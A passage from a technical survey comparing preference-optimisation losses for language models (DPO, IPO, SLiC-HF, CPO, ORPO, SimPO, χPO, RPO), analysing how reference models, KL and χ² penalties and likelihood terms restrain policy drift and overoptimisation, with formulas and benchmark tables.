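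Razin and colleagues found that adding a cross-entropy term prevented the fall in refusal rates on their refusal data. Training without that term on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates by more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. A likelihood term can therefore partly make up for badly chosen pairs, but choosing better pairs helped more in this test.

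Chen and colleagues changed the ranking loss itself. Their method, NCA, trains the model to judge each response separately, by estimating whether it came from the ideal policy or from the starting model. For a preference pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(r_better) − ½ log σ(−r_better) − ½ log σ(−r_worse)

where r is β log(π/π_ref) for each response. The two terms for the better response pull in opposite directions and balance at r = log 2. This is above the starting value of zero, so the loss pushes the preferred response up from its starting probability and pushes it back up if it later falls. In experiments, NCA prevented the fall in preferred responses that DPO showed, and it did better than DPO on mathematics and coding. Unlike cross-entropy, it still requires the reference model.

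### What the likelihood term provably does

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for adding cross-entropy. Many reward models are consistent with a fixed set of comparisons, and they can disagree widely about responses outside the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues judge a policy by how well it does, relative to a baseline policy, under the least favourable reward model that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, and they look for the policy that does best by this measure. A policy gains nothing from a response that scores highly only because the data barely constrain its reward, since some equally plausible reward model gives that response a low score.

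With a KL penalty of weight β included, they prove that this search is equivalent to minimising

L = L_DPO − ηβ E[ log π(y_base|x) ]

where y_base is a response from the baseline policy and η sets the weight of the pessimism. If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses in the data, the second term is ordinary cross-entropy on them. They call the method regularised preference optimisation, or RPO.

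The theorem compares RPO's policy with any other policy that the data cover well enough. With N comparisons, the shortfall in average true reward is at most proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound. This requires several assumptions:

- People choose between responses with the logistic probabilities that reward models assume.
- The true reward lies between 0 and some limit R, and is one of the reward models under consideration.
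- The set of reward models is compact and behaves like a convex set.
- The policy gives only responses that the reference model could also give.

This condition is weaker than the global coverage that DPO alone requires, because the data don't have to cover every possible policy. But the bound is loose because it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. It also applies to the exact solution, which a neural network may not reach.

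Liu, Lu and colleagues illustrate the method with three responses, a, b and c, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b, but c is actually the worst of the three. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, so it allows a policy that gives a half the time and c the other half. RPO's policy always gives a. The KL from the reference model is 0.86 nats for the DPO policy and 0.80 for the RPO policy, so the likelihood term leads to a much better policy at almost the same KL. This fits the view that cross-entropy guards against unknown responses better than the view that it keeps the model near its start.

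The experiments compared DPO and RPO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. The preferred responses kept clearly higher probabilities under RPO. On held-out prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, RPO won 56% of comparisons against DPO for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, so random variation alone could account for either. RPO also scored higher on two chat benchmarks, by margins that ranged from very small to moderate. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-adjusted win rate was 23.28% for one model, compared with 21.15% for DPO, and 15.51% for the other, compared with 15.36%.

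They set η to 0.005. If their code follows the printed objective, the cross-entropy term's gradient on the preferred response starts at only 1% of the size of DPO's. DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so a small likelihood weight may matter mostly late in training.

The theorem supports using cross-entropy *together with* a KL penalty, which is in the objective from the beginning and is needed in the proof to turn a reward model into a policy. The proof also assumes the logistic loss as a model of how people choose, so it doesn't cover SLiC-HF, which combines a hinge loss with cross-entropy and has no reference model.

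## Does a reference model inside the loss act as a KL penalty?

SLiC-HF and RRHF have no reference model in their losses. Many other methods that train on ranked pairs include one in the ranking loss and have no separate penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best known, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual view that the reference model implicitly builds the KL constraint into the loss. If that were fully true, a calibration method could get the effect of the penalty by adding the reference model's log-probabilities to its loss, without sampling from the policy.

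### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation uses the closed form of the penalised optimum π*, in which a response's reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). Nobody can compute the normalising term Z(x) for a language model, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Reward models use only the difference between two rewards to predict which response wins (the Bradley–Terry model), so Z(x) cancels:

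P(better beats worse) = σ(βρ)

ρ = log[ π*(y_better|x) / π_ref(y_better|x) ] − log[ π*(y_worse|x) / π_ref(y_worse|x) ]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues put the policy in the place of π* and fit it to the human choices by maximum likelihood:

L_DPO = −log σ(βρ)

Here ρ is how much the policy has widened the log-probability gap between the two responses since it was a copy of the reference model. The reference model sets the zero point of ρ, and β converts ρ into reward. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when σ(βρ) = 0.8, or ρ = (log 4)/β. The policy's odds of writing A rather than B are then 4 times the reference model's if β is 1, and 4¹⁰ times, or about a million, if β is 0.1. RLHF with the same β and a perfect reward model would have the same optimum.

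The gradient shows how little the reference model does during training:

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−βρ) [ ∇log π(y_better|x) − ∇log π(y_worse|x) ]

The reference model appears only in the weight σ(−βρ), which scales each pair's gradient without changing its direction. That direction is the same as in SLiC's ranking loss. But the gradient of the KL penalty lowers the probability of any response that the policy now makes too likely, whether or not the response is in the data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that DPO without the weight σ(−βρ) could make the model degenerate. A similar weight could be computed from the policy's log-probabilities alone, however, so this result doesn't show that DPO needs the reference model.

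### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) sets out when the two methods agree. The Bradley–Terry model must fit the preferences perfectly, RLHF must use the reward function that minimises the reward model's loss, and the data must cover every response that the reference model could give. With full coverage, no response outside the data can gain probability, so the gaps between responses determine the whole policy.

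Real datasets cover almost none of the possible responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues recommend drawing both responses in each pair from the reference model. When the responses come from another source, they first train a reference model on the preferred ones. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data, but the data still don't cover all possible responses.

Every policy is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward it implies, β log(π/π_ref), by the same algebra that identifies π* as the optimum. This is true of a DPO policy, but also of a policy that writes only gibberish, so this property puts no limit on how far a policy can be from the reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

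Measuring KL(π ‖ π_ref) would require samples from the policy, but the DPO loss uses only the pairs in the dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that each comparison fixes at most one difference between two log-probabilities, so a real dataset has too few comparisons to rule out policies that mostly write responses outside it.

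They checked whether training produces such policies in a small artificial task, where a network chooses one of three actions at each step. They trained it on a preferred sequence and then on a single comparison. With DPO and with two related losses, the network moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the comparison became less likely.

### Preferences that always go one way

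Azar and colleagues raise an objection that applies even when the data cover every response. Suppose people always prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model can give A a 100% chance of winning only if the difference in reward is infinite. An infinite difference divided by β is still infinite, so the best policy never produces B, however large β is.

Unanimous preferences are common in small samples, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. If each person has an 80% chance of preferring A, three people will all choose A 51% of the time.

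To fix this, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the policy's probability of winning a comparison, with a KL penalty, where DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its force. The table gives the probability of A at each method's optimum, for a reference model that writes A and B equally often and data that sample them equally:

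| β | DPO, A wins 80% | DPO, A always wins | IPO, A wins 80% | IPO, A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.512 |

In the third column β has no effect. RLHF has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues point out that its reward model never reaches an infinite gap, partly because engineers regularise it. If the reward model stopped at a gap of 5, a β of 10 would hold A at 62%. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. A real DPO run also stops at a finite gap, but on unanimous pairs that gap depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as β.

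*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) gives some experimental support for keeping an explicit model of preferences. Versions of DPO that repeatedly sample new responses usually do better than offline DPO, and Zhang found in controlled experiments that a key reason is their explicit preference model. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, trains a preference model and then distils it into the policy, so the policy doesn't learn directly from all-or-nothing labels. This should also help with unanimous labels, because a predicted probability of 95% gives the finite target ρ = 2.94/β.

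For a single labelled pair, the IPO loss is

L_IPO = ( ρ − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target for ρ is 5, so the policy's odds of writing the better response rather than the worse one should be about 148 times the reference model's. If ρ rises above 5, IPO pushes it back down, whereas DPO would keep pushing it up.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss, like DPO's, constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Azar and colleagues do prove that IPO's loss has a unique minimum when averaged over all possible comparisons, but only if the data cover the same responses as the reference model.

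Measuring the log-probability gap relative to the reference model can also preserve that model's mistakes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that an IPO loss of zero doesn't guarantee that the trained model will prefer the better response. If the reference model makes the worse response 403 times as likely as the better one (a gap of −6), raising the gap by the target of 5 still leaves the worse response 2.7 times as likely.

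### How SLiC differs from its relatives

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO, IPO and SLiC in a single family. Each applies a convex function f to βρ, and the three functions are standard losses for classifying examples into two groups. The numbers below are the strength with which each loss pushes βρ up, and a negative number means that it pulls βρ down:

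| Method | f(βρ) | βρ = 0 | βρ = 0.5 | βρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (βρ − 1)² | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Tang and colleagues set IPO's target for ρ at 1/β, so their β is twice that of Azar and colleagues. Tang and colleagues prove that the link with RLHF holds for the whole family. For each loss, the policy that minimises it is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward function that minimises the same loss.

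This gives the SLiC loss in the table the same theoretical connection to the KL penalty as DPO, but that loss is not the published one. Zhao and colleagues applied their hinge to the difference between the two log-probabilities, with no reference model.

With the margin δ and β both at 1, the two hinges stop pushing at different points. If training moves only this pair, the gap changes as follows:

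| Gap in the supervised model | Final gap, published SLiC | Final gap, hinge with reference |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 (moves by 6) | −4 (moves by 1) |
| 0.41 | 1 (moves by 0.59) | 1.41 (moves by 1) |
| 5 | 5 (does not move) | 6 (moves by 1) |

The published loss puts every pair in the right order, which moves the policy furthest where the supervised model was most wrong. With a reference model, the loss instead widens the likelihood gap between the two responses in every pair by the same amount. This limits the change for each pair but can leave the order wrong.

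Tang and colleagues also leave out SLiC's cross-entropy term, and the formula that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give for their SLiC runs includes a reference model but no cross-entropy term. The "SLiC" results in both papers therefore come from a method closer to DPO with a hinge loss. They help show whether a reference model in a hinge loss can restrain a policy, but they don't test the method Zhao and colleagues published.

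### The offline penalty and the true KL

To see how these losses restrain the policy, Tang and colleagues approximate them near the starting point, where ρ is small:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βρ + ½ f″(0) β²ρ²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so minimising the middle term widens the gap in the preferred direction. The last term acts as a built-in penalty on large movements in either direction. Relative to the middle term, this penalty is half as strong for DPO as for IPO, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same restraint near the start. The approximation doesn't suit the hinge, which is a straight line until its corner and so has no such penalty before the gap reaches its target.

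This offline penalty is closely related to the KL penalty. If the pairs came from the current policy, the gradient of the average ρ² would be proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), for much the same reason that the estimator k2 gives the right gradient. But the pairs come from a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with simple probability curves in which the offline penalty has several minima, some of them far from the reference model. Training could reduce the offline penalty by settling at one of these distant minima, leaving the true KL high.

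Tang and colleagues then measured the offline penalty and the KL while training language models on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. With a large β, the offline penalty stayed small and the KL rose and fell with it. With a small β, the policy moved further and the relationship weakened. Where the two were well correlated, the KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the offline penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. They conclude that a small change in the offline penalty can cause a much larger change in KL. Both ranges span a factor of 100, but the KL was roughly ten times as large, so the offline penalty was a poor measure of how far the policy had moved.

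They also compared the losses on quality, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. All the losses reached a similar peak at a similar KL, but the squared losses did so with β at about 1 and most of the others with β at about 10. At large β, the squared losses kept the KL lowest, the hinge loss was in the middle, and the logistic loss had among the highest KL. At small β, the choice of loss made little difference to the KL. When PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the summaries in a separate test, every loss did best with β between about 0.1 and 1. The best β depends on the set-up as well as on the loss.

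### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied the same rise and fall in more detail. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit comparisons, using DPO, IPO and the hinge with a reference model. For each they tried seven values of β, which they call KL budgets because a smaller β allows a larger KL. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, during and at the end of a single pass through the data.

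The value of β clearly affected the final KL with all three losses, so a reference model inside the loss does restrain the policy somewhat. But it didn't prevent overoptimisation, as win rates rose with KL up to a point and then fell. With larger KL budgets, the policy was often best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept growing.

At the same β, models of different sizes moved very different distances from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and started to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model was more stable, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimisation. IPO tended to have a lower KL than DPO or the hinge loss at the same β, as expected from Azar and colleagues' argument. The hinge loss performed much like DPO, so its corner gave no clear advantage here.

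The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in the square root of the KL, fits about equally well. So the data show that win rates rise and then fall, but not that offline methods follow the reinforcement learning curve in particular.

The decline wasn't visible in the statistics that offline training produces. For DPO and the hinge, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implied reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. For IPO there was a weak relation, but it disappeared among models of the same size. An engineer who wants to stop at the right time therefore has to sample from the policy and have a person or a model judge the samples, as with the direct version of SLiC-HF, which removes part of the convenience of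 offline training.

A tighter KL budget didn't reduce the policy's reliance on length either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its implied reward better for small models and small KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, learns the simplest pattern in the preferences first. This suggests that adding a reference model to the loss in SLiC-HF might not have stopped its summaries from getting longer. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the policy still overoptimised.

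All of these runs had a reference model, so the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the starting point, the learning rate and the single pass through the data.

### A stronger divergence

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty for offline data, even when an algorithm enforces it properly. As in Song and colleagues' analysis of coverage, the effect of a reward error can grow in proportion to how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does. In the KL divergence, a 1,000-fold increase counts as only log 1,000, or about 6.9.

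They propose adding the χ² divergence (chi-squared), which grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y|x) ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 )²

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets the optimal policy make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 times. Adding a χ² penalty with the same weight lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 times.

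The example with three summaries, where the reward model gives the ordinary one 0, the good one 1 and the exploit 3, shows the difference:

| Penalty | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| KL, β = 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.035 | 0.961 |
| KL, β = 1.25 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| KL + χ², β = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The combined penalty is stronger than KL alone at the same β, so the fairer comparison is between the last two rows, where the exploit is equally common. In those rows, the good summary appears 62% of the time with the combined penalty and 44% of the time with KL alone. The combined penalty does better because it restrains a response that has become eight times as likely much more than one that has become twice as likely.

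Huang and colleagues build this penalty into an offline loss in the same way that DPO builds in KL. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation or χPO, replaces each log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with

φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

and limits how large the resulting difference can get. This also gives the loss some hold on absolute probabilities. Suppose the preferred response has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely. Halving both probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but in χPO it narrows the gap between the two values of φ from 2.89 to 2.14, so the loss goes up. The protection fades once both responses are far less likely than they were at the start, because z is then close to zero and φ is almost the same as the logarithm.

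The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy π*. With n comparisons, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to √(C/n), where

C = E_π*[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] = 1 + 2χ²(π* ‖ π_ref)

If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model gives that response half the time, the policy's C is 2. If the reference model gives it once in a million times, C is a million. χPO's guarantee depends only on the C of the policy it is compared with, whereas DPO's depends on the largest C among all the policies the model could represent. χPO can therefore perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

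The theorem assumes that the pairs come from the reference model, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal policy, and that the implied rewards are bounded. The theorem's bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 22,000 when R is 5. Getting the best rate also requires a value of β that Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose from data.

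They also prove that the guarantee Liu, Lu and colleagues gave for DPO with a cross-entropy term can fail when the set of policies isn't convex. For real language models it generally isn't, so in the worst case, adding both a reference model and a cross-entropy term to the ranking loss doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

For their experiment they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the win rates, averaged over three runs:

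| β | Passes through the data | DPO (%) | χPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the two methods are about equal. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings. It still overoptimised at β = 0.05, losing 8 points between the second and fourth passes. Its KL from the reference model was also much lower than DPO's at the same β, so some of the difference probably comes from stronger regularisation overall rather than the shape of the χ² penalty. One DPO policy won only 0.5% of its comparisons, even though its loss included a reference model throughout training.

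## What happens when there is no reference model at all?

A reference model inside the loss restrains a policy only loosely, and it takes extra memory and time. CPO, ORPO and SimPO, all from 2024, leave it out. They are closely related to likelihood calibration because they train a policy to give better responses a higher probability than worse ones. CPO and ORPO keep a cross-entropy term on the better response, as SLiC-HF does. SimPO has no such term, so apart from SLiC's version without regularisation, it is the closest to a test of a ranking loss with nothing added to restrain the policy.

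### Two methods that keep a likelihood term

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, set out to improve ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. Their loss is

L = −log σ( s log π(y_better|x) − s log π(y_worse|x) ) − log π(y_better|x)

where s is a scaling constant (the paper writes it β). The first part is DPO's loss with a uniform distribution as the reference model. A uniform distribution gives every response the same probability, so it cancels. The result is SLiC-HF's objective with a logistic loss in place of the hinge.

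A KL penalty towards a uniform distribution would be a weak safeguard, because

KL(π ‖ uniform) = constant − H(π)

Without a reference model, the KL penalty only rewards entropy, and rewarding entropy did not stop Ziegler and colleagues' policy from writing gibberish. CPO therefore has to rely on its likelihood term to keep the text sensible.

Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem. If the reference model were the ideal policy, one that matches the distribution of preferred responses, then CPO's ranking loss would be an upper bound on DPO's loss, up to a constant, so minimising CPO's loss would also limit DPO's. But this assumption makes the reference model the goal of training instead of its starting point, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the policy to stay near the supervised model.

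The likelihood term comes from a separate constraint that keeps KL(preferred data ‖ π) small. This also ties the policy to good responses rather than to its starting point. The choice of target mattered because human translations were often poor. For translation into English, one automatic evaluator scored ALMA's version above the human one 73% of the time, and another 60%. Xu and colleagues therefore collected translations from people, GPT-4 and ALMA, and used the highest-scoring one as the target. They also trained only 0.1% of the model's parameters on about 22,000 pairs, which probably also limited the drift.

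Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, went further and merged preference training with supervised fine-tuning. They had noticed that when they fine-tuned a small model on preferred responses alone, the rejected responses became more probable too. Their loss adds a correction for this:

L = −log p(y_better) − w log σ( log[ odds(y_better) / odds(y_worse) ] )

Here log p is the average log-probability per token, odds(y) is p/(1 − p), and w is the weight of the ranking part, which was set to 0.1 for Mistral 7B. Suppose p is 0.4 for the better response and 0.5 for the worse one. The likelihood term pushes the better response's log p up with a strength of 1. The ranking part adds only 0.10 to this and pushes the worse response's log p down with a strength of 0.12. ORPO is thus mostly supervised training, and *RainbowPO* (2024) describes its likelihood term as regularisation.

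In its original form, ORPO starts from a pretrained model, so there is no supervised model for the policy to drift from. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 6.35% of comparisons after ORPO and 0.78% after supervised training and DPO. However, the DPO baseline may have been weak. In the same experiments, Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the text that Llama 2 produced after supervised training and DPO.

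### How SimPO works

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed both the reference model and the likelihood term:

L = −log σ( (s/|y_better|) log π(y_better|x) − (s/|y_worse|) log π(y_worse|x) − γ )

The loss compares average log-probabilities per token, like RRHF's, and γ is a target margin.

Averaging a response's log-probability over its tokens corrects for length, which is part of what the reference model does in DPO. Suppose that a supervised model gives every token a log-probability of about −1, and that people prefer a 300-token response to a 200-token one. The totals are −300 and −200, so a loss based on totals treats the pair as badly misranked and updates the model at full strength. If people had preferred the shorter response, the loss would treat the pair as correctly ranked and barely update the model. The model would then learn mainly from pairs in which people preferred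 the longer response. DPO avoids much of this by subtracting the reference model's totals, which include the same length effect.

When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the policy wrote long, repetitive text. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setup and from 32.1% to 19.1% in another.

Raising SimPO's target margin γ moves the policy further instead of restraining it. SLiC's hinge loss stops pushing two responses apart once their gap reaches its margin δ, but SimPO's logistic loss still pushes at half strength when the scaled gap reaches γ. With the values for Mistral (s = 2 and γ = 1.6), this happens when the average log-probabilities differ by 0.8 per token. For two 200-token responses, that is a total gap of 160, compared with a margin of 10 in SLiC and 1 in SLiC-HF. With γ at zero, the push at that gap would be only 0.17 of full strength. Meng and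 colleagues found that a larger γ also made preferred responses less probable on average, and that win rates rose and then fell as γ grew.

The training settings are therefore the main restraint on SimPO. Each run made one pass through the data, at a learning rate between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

### Win rates against DPO

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two ways. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on public conversations and then on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In the Instruct set-up, they started from the developers' chat models, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a ranking model to pick the best and worst. The Instruct set-up is closer to the main version of SLiC-HF, where the pairs also come from the starting model.

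The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge:

| Method | Restraint in the loss | Mistral Base (%) | Mistral Instruct (%) | Llama 3 Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 8.4 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | Cross-entropy | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | Cross-entropy | 10.9 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| CPO | Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 23.8 | 28.9 |
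| ORPO | Cross-entropy | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| DPO | Reference model | 15.1 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | None | 21.5 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

On Llama 3 Base, SimPO had a win rate of 22.0% and DPO had 18.2%. The paper's two tables for that model are inconsistent about which results belong to RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. SimPO also beat DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions.

Meng and colleagues tuned every method, which many earlier comparisons had not done, but they tuned some more extensively than others. They tried the same four learning rates for each method, plus 12 combinations of other settings for SimPO, 16 for SLiC-HF and three values of β for DPO.

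The SimPO paper describes the method as exploiting length very little. In the Mistral Base set-up, though, SimPO's answers were twice as long as the supervised model's, while DPO's were about 1.6 times as long. CPO includes a likelihood term, but its answers in the Mistral Instruct set-up were still nearly twice as long as the starting model's.

Dropping the reference model saved a modest amount of time and memory. Xu and colleagues say that DPO doubles memory use and processing time, but Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut running time by only about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with DPO. They add that DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if the reference model is run separately from training, which is possible because the responses are fixed and the reference model needs to score each one only once.

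### How far SimPO moved

Meng and colleagues call SimPO's KL divergence from the starting model "reasonably small". They measured it on preferred responses from a held-out dataset, not on the policy's own samples, so the measurement, like SLiC's KL term, can miss drift that would increase the RLHF penalty.

Raising s reduced the KL for SimPO, though less than raising β did for DPO. At a given γ, a larger s brings the push down to half strength at a smaller gap. When γ is 1.6, that gap is 0.8 per token if s is 2 and 0.16 if s is 10. In the Mistral Base set-up, smaller values of β gave better win rates despite the larger KL, and Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may not be worthwhile.

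They give three reasons why the policy stayed close without a penalty:

- The learning rate was small.
- The preference data covered many subjects and tasks.
- Language models can learn from new data without forgetting what they knew.

The third reason comes close to restating the result, and Meng and colleagues did not test the second separately. They did test the learning rate, after users reported that the released Llama 3 model had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows SimPO runs from the same chat model, which differ only in learning rate:

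| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | School mathematics (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the win rate by 9 points and lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. At 10⁻⁵, a model trained with SimPO can produce incoherent sentences or repeat the same text over and over. SLiC-HF and RRHF used learning rates at least that high with a cross-entropy term, but on other models, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

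The starting model matters too. SimPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model from 51.1% to between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates up to 10⁻⁶. The model's mathematics score never fell below its starting value of 87.4%. Meng and colleagues don't know why Gemma was much more robust than Llama.

In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues that used responses from outside sources, SimPO produced large drift, which is another reason for caution. Meng and colleagues accept that a model trained with SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates, though they saw no collapse in well-tuned runs.

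### What a likelihood term protects

Forgetting in mathematics gives a clearer comparison of the restraints than KL does, because Meng and colleagues measured it for every method. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its scores are lower than those above because the test format was different:

| Method | Mistral Base (%) | Mistral Instruct (%) | Llama 3 Base (%) | Llama 3 Instruct (%) |
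|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

DPO's reference model gave little protection. On Llama 3 Instruct, DPO lost 19 points and SimPO, which has no reference model, lost 18. SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which have likelihood terms, never lost more than about 4 points. A likelihood term doesn't always prevent large losses, though, since RRHF has one and still collapsed on Mistral Base.

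One possible explanation is that the methods with likelihood terms changed the model less, since most of them also gained less on AlpacaEval. This doesn't fit ORPO on Mistral Base, which had nearly the same win rate as DPO (14.7% and 15.1%) but almost twice the mathematics score. However, training with cross-entropy on good answers can improve a model's mathematics as well as preserve it, so ORPO's score isn't evidence that it stayed closer to the supervised model.

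Meng and colleagues then added a cross-entropy term to SimPO itself, using Llama 3 Instruct and pairs labelled by a stronger reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering most of the lost accuracy, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. DPO trained on the same pairs had a win rate of 48.2%, so SimPO beat DPO on this benchmark only without the added term.

Halving the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷ seems to have been a better tradeoff. SimPO without the likelihood term then had a 44.6% win rate and lost only 1.5 points on the other version of the mathematics test. Meng and colleagues tried the likelihood term only on the version with the best chat scores, so giving the term a smaller weight or using a different learning rate might have produced a better result.

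### Was removing the reference model what helped?

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways: it has no reference model, it averages over tokens, and it has a target margin. To learn which change helped, we can compare losses that differ only in the reference model. Meng and colleagues report the necessary results in two separate experiments, one that removed parts of SimPO and one that added them to DPO. Put side by side, the AlpacaEval win rates are as follows:

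| Set-up | Other features of the loss | No reference model (%) | With reference model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | Margin only | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Base | Averaging only | 16.8 | 21.0 |
| Mistral Instruct | Margin only | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Mistral Instruct | Averaging only | 30.9 | 21.7 |

The version with the reference model did better in three of the four pairs. On Mistral Base, DPO with averaging came within half a point of full SimPO. Much of SimPO's advantage there seems to come from averaging, which can be used with or without a reference model. On Mistral Instruct, averaging helped only when there was no reference model. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths. They didn't test a loss with all three features. Each result also comes from a single run, and the win rates have a standard deviation of more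 than 1 point. The table measures only quality, so it doesn't show whether the reference model reduced drift.

### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

A reference model can also hinder training. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examine pairs where the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. DPO measures the policy's progress relative to the reference model, so on these pairs its gradient shrinks before the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

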